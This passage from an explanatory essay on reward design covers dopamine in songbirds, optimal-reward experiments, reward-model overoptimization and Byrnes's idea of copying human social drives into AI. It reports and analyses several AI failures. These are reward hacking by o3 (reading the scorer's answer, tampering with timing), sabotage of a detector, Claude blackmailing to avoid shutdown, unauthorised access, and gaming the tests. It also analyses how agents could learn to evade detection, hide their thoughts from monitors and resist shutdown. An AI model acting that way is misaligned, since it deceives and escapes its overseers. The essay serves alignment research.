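The study measured quality by how closely a song matched the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's. If dopamine had steered a bird towards a song unlike the tutor's, that song would have become its adult song and the result would have looked much the same. Other studies did compare young birds' songs with the tutor's. *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance* (Achiro, Shen and Bottjer, 2017) reports neurons in young finches whose firing depended on how closely a syllable matched the tutor's. The review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches copy their tutors poorly when Area X has lost its dopamine. This suggests that dopamine is necessary for copying, though nobody has yet shown that raising or lowering it for a single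 syllable steers a young bird's song.

The dopamine signal also changes with practice, much as the response to juice moves to the light that predicts it. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* reports a dopamine signal at the start of the song when birds were about 89 days old, but none at 70 days.

The finch's method depends on the memory staying fixed while the bird practises. A bird that could adjust its memory to fit its singing would get a perfect score for any noise. Similarly, an agent with a learned standard must not be able to adjust that standard to fit its own behaviour.

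### When the best reward is not the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what kind of reward function evolution should favour. They start with a fitness function F, which gives a number to an agent's whole life, such as how much it ate. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it:

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(life of an agent that learns from r)

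The average covers all the environments the agent might be in. Using fitness itself as r*, with a reward of 1 for each meal, would be correct for an agent that always found the best policy, but real agents have short lives and limited abilities.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards:

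| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst does not count towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food had such a penalty. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and, in one version, appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself, so the agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning when the food appeared.

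The most extreme result comes from the 2010 follow-up by Singh and colleagues. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see a worm only when standing on it, and after each meal the next worm appeared in a different corridor. Over 10,000 steps, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms when its reward was for eating, 60.5 when it moved at random, and 408.7 with the best reward function:

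reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bird with the food-only reward did badly because it could not remember which corridors it had already checked, and it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The large bonus for actions not taken recently kept the bird moving. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed the problem permanently, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and this bird needed a different one.

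In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) examined how the benefit depends on the agent's limits. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. A bird that could plan eight steps, enough to reach any worm, did best with the plain reward for eating. The special reward helped only birds whose planning limits fell between these two, and it sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

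When the worm was hidden again, the bird got 0.0745 worms per step with the best reward. A bird with a suitable memory got 0.1153 with the plain reward. Improving the agent therefore helped more than changing the reward, although it is not always possible. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the goal. If so, such rewards should help less as agents improve.

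This approach also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward function has to be tested on many simulated lives. Later methods adjust the reward gradually while the agent learns, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* describes, and Devidze developed a method in which the agent designs its own bonuses. But somebody still has to give all of these methods a fitness function or some other statement of the goal, whereas in nature reproduction plays that role without anyone specifying it.

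### How people write rewards

Most designers search for a good reward function by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward function this way. They also studied how well the method works, using a version of the task with food and water.

They first tested 5,196 reward functions on the same learning program with different settings. One function gave +0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent was fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of its 400,000 training steps, compared with only 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward functions' rankings under different settings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because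 each function had only ten runs per setting, but the largest differences held up over 1,000 further runs.

If the best reward compensates for a particular agent's weaknesses, as in the optimal-reward argument, it may not suit another agent. A designer who changes the learning program may then have to redesign the reward.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and train an agent. The agent could learn from the plain goal, a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97 per cent of the participants added other rewards or penalties. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard learning program. Counting all 15 as cases of overfitting relies on a fairly broad definition, because it includes discarded rewards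 that did worse under the participant's own settings but better under someone else's.

A more serious problem is that 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 for being both, which they considered worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

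A rough calculation for food and water nine steps apart shows why. Suppose the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps (10 × 1 = 10), then gets thirsty and walks back (9 × −1 = −9). It receives 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, whereas it could receive up to 0.3 per step by standing at the water. The participant ranked the states sensibly, but the agent maximises total reward over time. Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent ranked states this way and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up.

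### Models of human judgement

For many tasks, people cannot write down the goal at all, but they can say which of two results they prefer. Developers of language models collect many such comparisons and train a network, called a reward model, to predict them. The model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

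The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when they differ by 1, 88 per cent when they differ by 2 and 98 per cent when they differ by 4. It depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every score does not change it.

When a person chooses *a*, training widens the gap between the reward for *a* and the reward for the alternative in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. The value of 1 − P is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.12 at a gap of 2. As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the model learns from the difference between what happened and what it predicted.

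The method resembles the way experimenters infer subjective value from a monkey's choices, and it has a similar limit. A score reflects how reliably people choose an answer, not how much the choice matters. If 98 per cent of people prefer an answer with tidy formatting, it scores 3.9 higher than the alternative. If only 88 per cent notice that an answer gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, it scores only 2 lower.

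A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail when a language model trains against it. Suppose the score of an ordinary answer equals its true quality, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10, although its true quality is −2. The table shows the average result when the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

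| Answers generated | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a few candidates improves the answers. As the number of candidates grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one that the reward model has mistakenly scored too high, and this is hard to detect from the score because it keeps rising. Training a language model on the score has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

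Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a small model, the score the large model gave rose and then fell.

The problem also appears in the training of leading models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, reports a run in which the reward model's score kept rising while the language model got worse at programming problems. DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Using the scores for fewer steps limits the damage but does not correct the reward model. To correct it, developers have to collect new human judgements of the answers that it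 scores too highly.

### Rewards from checkable answers

The alternative to learned judges is to reward only results that a program can check. This approach is older than language models. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes AlphaGo, a Go program whose reward, like the chess reward described earlier, depended only on winning or losing. Even this reward needed some design. Go's traditional rules leave a few rare endings unclear, so the programmers had to choose a version that a computer could score.

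Rewards for only winning and losing can be slow to learn from. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 normally had a reward with many terms, and it trained about ten times more slowly when researchers used only the win-or-loss reward. Extra terms also have risks. Sony's racing program got a reward for progress around the track, and it learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough instead of risking a collision. The designers had to add a reward for overtaking.

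DeepSeek's 2025 paper was an early demonstration that checkable rewards could work on a large scale for language models. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Nobody had to judge the steps of its reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a reward model because the language model might exploit it. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

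But a program that checks answers can have flaws too. If three tests check a function meant to sort lists, a function that just stores the three expected answers will pass without being able to sort anything. Getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want is called reward hacking.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes much more elaborate cases. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of tasks. One likely reason is that the model could read the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its solution was what the user intended, it answered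 no all ten times, so ignorance of the user's wishes does not explain the cheating.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model learned to cheat on programming tests during training. When the researchers later asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. They had made cheating more likely by first training the model on documents that described the tricks, so the result doesn't show how common such sabotage is, only that it is possible.

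Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a similar warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping, and that they are learning to game the grading. The cases above support this, at least for programming tasks.

### What a learned reward adds to a sound checker

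A checker is sound if it gives a reward exactly when the agent has reached the goal. Software tests rarely meet this standard. A program that checks every step of a mathematical proof comes close, as long as the theorem it checks is the one people meant. In that case, a learned reward cannot describe the goal more accurately, but it may still help the agent reach it.

Suppose an agent solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per round of training. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8 per cent. In almost every round, all eight get a reward of 0, which gives the agent no basis for preferring one attempt to another. A learned estimate of progress could show which attempt came closest. Such an estimate is a value function, and the safest way to use it is as a potential, because its errors then cannot change which policy is best.

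A sound checker also measures nothing beyond what it tests. A proof can be correct but unreadable, so a developer may also want a learned judge of clarity. If a correct proof earns 1 and clarity earns up to 0.5, a clear but wrong proof can earn 0.5. An honest but unclear attempt with a 40 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of only 0.4. If the developer rewards clarity only when the proof is correct, a wrong proof earns nothing however the judge scores it, though the judge's mistakes can still lead the agent to choose a worse correct proof.

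## Whether to model AI reward functions on human drives

A checker can only reward goals that a program can test, and caring about people is not one of them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, suggests looking for a suitable reward function in the human brain, since most people do care about others at least some of the time. His argument has five steps:

- Developers will train the most capable agents mainly by reward.
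- A reward that depends only on outward behaviour also teaches an agent not to get caught.
- Human social drives, such as sympathy, show that some reward functions lead to care for others.
- These drives depend partly on what a person is thinking, not only on what the person does.
- Researchers could find these drives in the brain, edit them and build them into AI.

Byrnes writes mainly about "brain-like AGI", a general artificial intelligence, not yet built, that would learn by methods similar to the brain's. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a similar plan for AI in general, as one of several ways neuroscience might help.

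### A learning system and a steering system

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part starts out blank. He says the "learning subsystem", whose output is useless at birth and improves with experience, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala. The "steering subsystem", which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified reflexes and drives, and sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. On this view, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status because their steering subsystems reward different things, although their learning subsystems work in much the same way.

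The learning system and the hardwired system each need their own senses. Mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it is often a bird. The genome cannot link this reaction to the visual cortex, since there is no way to know in advance which cortical cells will learn to represent the shape. The reaction depends instead on a simpler visual system in the brainstem. An artificial agent is similar when its reward function has its own sensors.

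*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, relates the two systems to cell types. Atlases of the mouse brain show that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby areas have the most kinds of neuron. According to the preprint, this is because a learning system can grow by adding copies of one circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, whereas a steering system needs a specialized circuit for each task. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in time with breathing.

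This fits Byrnes's division, but swallowing is not a reward, so the variety of cells does not show how much of the steering system computes rewards. The preprint is also not independent support, because its two authors credit Byrnes with the idea and thank him for help with the writing. It cites more direct evidence from rodent experiments, in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itching, nausea or the effects of social isolation.

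Some researchers reject the division. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, to disagree that the cortex starts out blank. If they are right, some social drives may lie partly in the cortex, and a search of the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss them.

Byrnes sorts the drives that a designer could give an AI into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Would developers include them by default? |
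|---|---|---|
| Drives that intelligence may require | Curiosity, attention to speech and faces | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, sense of fairness, hunger, disgust | No |
| Drives that no animal has | Raising the balance of a bank account | Yes |

He expects developers to leave out the social drives because nobody knows how they work and an AI can be intelligent without them. A drive to raise a bank balance is easy to program, and it would work well until the AI became able to hack the bank.

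### What fixes value in the first place

Schultz's account explains much more about how the brain uses value than about what determines it. Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula gives one possible explanation of what determines the value of water and food, but not of friendship or approval.

Byrnes makes the same complaint about AI in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, writing that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared more about how to maximise a reward function than about what it should be. Mineault and colleagues likewise find surprisingly little work on how the brain encodes its built-in rewards, apart from studies of songbirds. This neglect is a good reason to do the research, though it does not show that it will succeed.

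Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking that even a desire for justice must come from the steering system. One is that a learning algorithm doesn't develop such desires by itself. If MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression. A third, philosophical reason is that a system that only learns to predict its sensory input learns what is the case, and such facts don't imply what ought to be.

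### A test from language models

Language models learn a great deal about human behavior from text before they receive any reward, so the MuZero example does not apply to them. That prior learning also makes them a useful test of how much behavior depends on the reward function.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines why an earlier version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down in fictional dilemmas. The researchers concluded that faulty rewards were not the main cause. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from text, including stories about dangerous AI.

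They then tried several kinds of further training. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, on average, in three such tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the model explaining its values | About 30 million | 3% |
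| More of these examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour had little effect unless they included the reasons for it. Training on examples of advice was the most efficient, although the tests required the model to act on its own rather than give advice. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Gains of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

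Reward is only one influence on a language model's behaviour. Developers can also change the text it is trained on and the reasons it learns to give. But these methods have not solved the problem. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the model's results on separate, broader audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out an Anthropic research team's plans, Lindsey (2026) warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

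Real incidents are a further reason for caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These explanations do not show which part of the training was at fault.

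Byrnes can accept these results because he thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating text. His argument concerns agents that get their abilities mainly from reward, and he extends it to future language models only if they come to do the same. Language models have already become more like these agents, since developers now use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason and program. The evidence from Claude is weaker for models whose abilities depend less on human text.

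### Not stealing and not getting caught

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in use is behaviorist, including the learned judges and answer-checkers described earlier. Curiosity rewards are an exception, since they depend on how well the agent predicts what it sees.

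The trouble with such rewards is that a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a theft brings a reward of 1 and getting caught costs 10. If q is the chance of getting caught, a theft is worth

1 − 10q

When q is 0.2, this is −1, so the agent does better by not stealing. If the agent learns to hide its thefts and lowers q to 0.05, it gets +0.5 from each theft. Even with a penalty of 100, the agent still gains from stealing when q is below 0.01.

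As long as developers catch every theft, the rewards are equally consistent with an agent that dislikes stealing and one that dislikes getting caught. Every theft they miss strengthens the motive to avoid detection. Byrnes expects the result to be "scheming", where an AI cooperates while looking for a chance to escape control. Developers now correct bad behaviour by turning the agent off, changing the reward and retraining the agent. Byrnes argues that this will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

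This argument is about what training favours, and it does not show how often agents will scheme. The reward hacking described earlier shows that models learn to exploit gaps in a checker. Hiding from developers over a long period would take much more planning, and an agent might settle on honest habits before it discovers that hidden theft brings reward.

### Reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner raised the more basic objection that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that an agent need not end up wanting the reward itself. For example, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to want a tidy room rather than the reward.

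One of Byrnes's own examples supports this. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce a large reward, but they act on their value function, which rates taking it as bad. Since they never take the drug, they never get the reward that would change their minds. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, to deliberately change what they will find rewarding.

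The objection weakens both the fear that a trained agent will do anything to get more reward and the case for copying human drives, because an agent rewarded for compassion might not become compassionate. Byrnes accepts that both failures are possible. If training fits the agent's desires too closely to the reward function, the agent exploits every flaw in it. For example, an agent rewarded for positive human feedback might threaten people until they give it. If training stops early, the agent's desires depend on whatever it happened to learn first.

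He expects a close fit to be the more common outcome for agents that never stop learning. He compares them to children who grow up and move to a distant city, where they tend to adopt the habits that suit them there, whatever their parents taught them. But the people who refuse the drug are still learning too. Their desires stay different from their rewards because they can foresee what would change their desires and avoid it, and a capable AI could presumably do the same.

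### How a thought can be rewarding

Byrnes thinks human social drives do more than teach people to avoid getting caught, because the drives respond to thoughts. Realising that a remark made an hour ago was a compliment feels good immediately, although nothing outside the person's head has changed. Thinking about a friend's pain is unpleasant even if the friend is far away.

To explain this, he supposes that the steering system has an innate detector for large spiders and that seeing one is unpleasant. If that were the only signal, closing your eyes would end the unpleasantness. The brain therefore also needs an unpleasant signal when a person merely believes that a spider is nearby, but the genome can't specify which cells will represent that belief.

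Byrnes proposes that the learning system contains predictors, which he calls "thought assessors". Each learns to predict a particular signal from the steering system, using whatever is active in the learning system at the time. A predictor that has learned from the sight of spiders will also respond to the thought of one, because seeing a spider and thinking of one produce similar activity in the learning system. That response can itself trigger the unpleasant signal. An essay in the magazine Asterisk applies this idea to the shame of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The steering system has no concept of a scientist, but a predictor can connect the learned concept to an innate reaction.

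An ordinary predictor would soon unlearn its response to a friend's pain. Suppose the response is 1 when the friend is present and the learning rate is 0.1. Each time the person thinks of the friend in private, the innate detector detects nobody, and the response falls by a tenth. After 20 such thoughts it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Byrnes suggests that the brain sets the learning rate to zero when no person is present, so the response stays at 1.

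He illustrates the effect with a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and give him a cup of bubble tea. He would refuse to press it even though nobody would find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI with a behaviorist reward function would not have this reason to refuse.

The same mechanism could explain pride. People get a faint version of the reward for real approval when they imagine that friends can see them, and Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day.

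The closest biological evidence comes from the songbirds described earlier, which compare their own singing with a remembered song. They show that a brain can use something it has learned to compute reward, but not that human sympathy works this way. Even the Asterisk essay, which is favorable to Byrnes, says that his account of particular social instincts still lacks many biological details.

### Hiding thoughts as well as actions

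An AI rewarded for its thoughts may learn to disguise them rather than change them. Suppose designers build a detector that reads an AI's internal activity and penalises any plan to deceive. The AI can avoid the penalty by giving up deception or by planning it in a form the detector doesn't recognise. The earlier calculation applies again, with q as the chance that the detector recognises the plan.

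People do something similar when they avoid thinking about suffering they would rather not prevent. An AI could learn this by accident, because training would favour any way of thinking that happened to escape the penalty.

One advantage of Byrnes's fixed predictors is that the AI could not gradually train them to ignore deception. But the AI's concepts keep changing as it learns, and a fixed predictor might no longer recognise them. To update the predictor, designers would need new, correctly labelled examples of deceptive thoughts, which are harder to collect if the AI hides its thoughts.

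Scoring only an AI's written reasoning would be simpler but less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so such a score would miss a larger share of its thinking.

Byrnes himself doubts that researchers can make brain-like AI safe just by reading its thoughts, because the AI would have millions of concepts, many of them hard to describe, and they would change as it learned. This doesn't quite contradict his proposal, because a thought assessor learns its connections automatically. Nobody has to understand every concept, just as no one has to read a person's neurons for that person to feel sympathy. But designers who don't understand the concepts would struggle to check that the assessor had learned sympathy and not something that resembles it.

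### People with these drives do harm

Humans are an awkward model for safe AI because they fight wars, favour their own groups and seek power. Mineault and colleagues raise this objection and reply that designers should copy human traits selectively, for example by keeping cooperation and leaving out aggression.

Byrnes supports selective copying with the case of high-functioning sociopaths. They can be very intelligent and answer questions about ethics correctly, but ethics does not motivate them. He concludes that intelligence does not make people want to behave well, and that sociopaths lack the innate social drives that do. His evidence is informal, since it rests partly on a couple of people he has known. It is better evidence that intelligence can exist without care than that adding a drive would produce care.

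Leaving out the bad drives may be harder than it sounds. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes human drives as a system of checks and balances, in which many oppose one another. If fear of disapproval limits ambition, for instance, removing the fear could make the ambition worse. A single drive can also have good and bad effects. In Byrnes's account, the wish for approval makes people proud of following shared norms and makes them mock a stranger for wearing the wrong jeans.

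Human drives also evolved among people of roughly equal power. An AI might be far more capable than anyone around it and able to copy itself. Nobody knows whether sympathy would still restrain it. The Asterisk essay accepts that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence. Mineault and colleagues add that AI may need different values from ours, because agents that want the same things may compete for them.

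### Identifying the brain's reward function

Researchers have to find human drives before designers can edit them. Mineault and colleagues examine several methods for doing this, and their evidence shows how hard it is.

One method is to train neural networks on different objectives and see which network's activity best matches the brain's. Brain-Score, a collection of benchmarks, measures such matches. Its scores on nine vision datasets stayed roughly flat for six years.

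A good match between a network and the brain does not show which objective the brain has, because networks with quite different objectives can learn similar features of language. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting English speakers' brain responses to podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains were not translating German.

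Another method is to work backwards from dopamine. The formula for the prediction error gives

reward = δ + V(present state) − γV(next state)

Researchers would need to know the animal's predictions as well as δ, and different predictions give different rewards. Take the trained monkey that sees a light and then gets juice, with γ = 1. Two reward functions fit its responses equally well:

| | Light | Juice after the light | No juice after the light |
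|---|---|---|---|
| Juice is the reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The light is the reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The light has a value of 1 if juice is the reward, and 0 if the light itself is the reward, because no further reward is expected after it. In both cases, the prediction errors are +1 at the light, 0 at the juice and −1 when the juice is missing. The two reward functions differ only by a potential of the kind Ng and colleagues studied, so they also favour the same choices.

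The difference matters to a designer who wants to edit the reward function, but not to one who copies all of it. If the designer deletes the reward for juice from the first function, the agent has nothing to pursue. The second function has no reward for juice to delete, and the agent still seeks the light. Researchers can look back at the monkey's first trials with the light, before it had learned to expect anything, but they cannot do the same for an adult's wish to be liked.

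A third method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain an animal's behaviour. It has the same ambiguity and usually assumes that the animal chooses rationally. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining it with dopamine recordings. They also warn that the brain's reward function changes with age and social setting, so there may be no single function to find, even for one person.

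Byrnes would avoid much of this difficulty by studying the steering system directly. An adult's behaviour mixes innate drives with decades of learning, but the innate circuits are smaller and the genome specifies them. If researchers could trace which signals enter a circuit and where its output goes, they would not have to guess the reward from behaviour. They have begun tracing such circuits for social needs in mice and for several drives in flies. No one knows whether the circuits for human sympathy are simple enough to trace, and Byrnes admits that they might be a frightful mess.

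### Drives that switch off

Some drives unrelated to sympathy might make AI safer. Thirst fades as a person drinks, whereas the imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips never has enough. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an agent with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from making paperclips, and so would probably stop before it caused a catastrophe.

Suppose an agent has a setpoint of 100 paperclips, and its drive is the square of the shortage or surplus. Like an animal that has drunk enough, the agent has no reason to get more once it has 100.

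A satiable drive limits how much an agent wants, but not how far it will go to secure it. An agent that wants 100 paperclips, and whose drive is the square of any shortage, has a reason to protect them even when it has all 100. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will take them all, the expected drive is 0.01 × 100², or 100, which is as bad as a certain shortage of ten paperclips. Even a chance of 1 in 10,000 is as bad as one missing paperclip. The agent could therefore keep adding guards, and it might resist people who want to switch it off, because it could not replace lost paperclips once it was off.

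Some human drives are never fully satisfied. People can store food as fat, and Mineault and colleagues note that the reward for eating never fades completely, which may contribute to obesity. They also report a suggestion that the brain handles money the same way as food. An agent with ten satiable drives and one drive for money could still pursue money without limit, and companies have a financial reason to want such an agent.

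Satiable drives might be more useful when combined with a drive about how the agent acts. Byrnes sketches an AI that rates each plan on whether there will be many paperclips and whether people will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because an AI that only wanted people to end up in control could take over now and give control back later.

Suppose an AI gets 1,000 points for keeping people in control and 1 point for every paperclip. A plan that produces a million paperclips would outweigh the loss of control. If the points for paperclips stop at 10, no number of paperclips can make up for a guaranteed loss of control. The AI would still accept a risk of up to 1 per cent that people lose control to get those 10 points, so the designer would have to decide how large a risk to allow.
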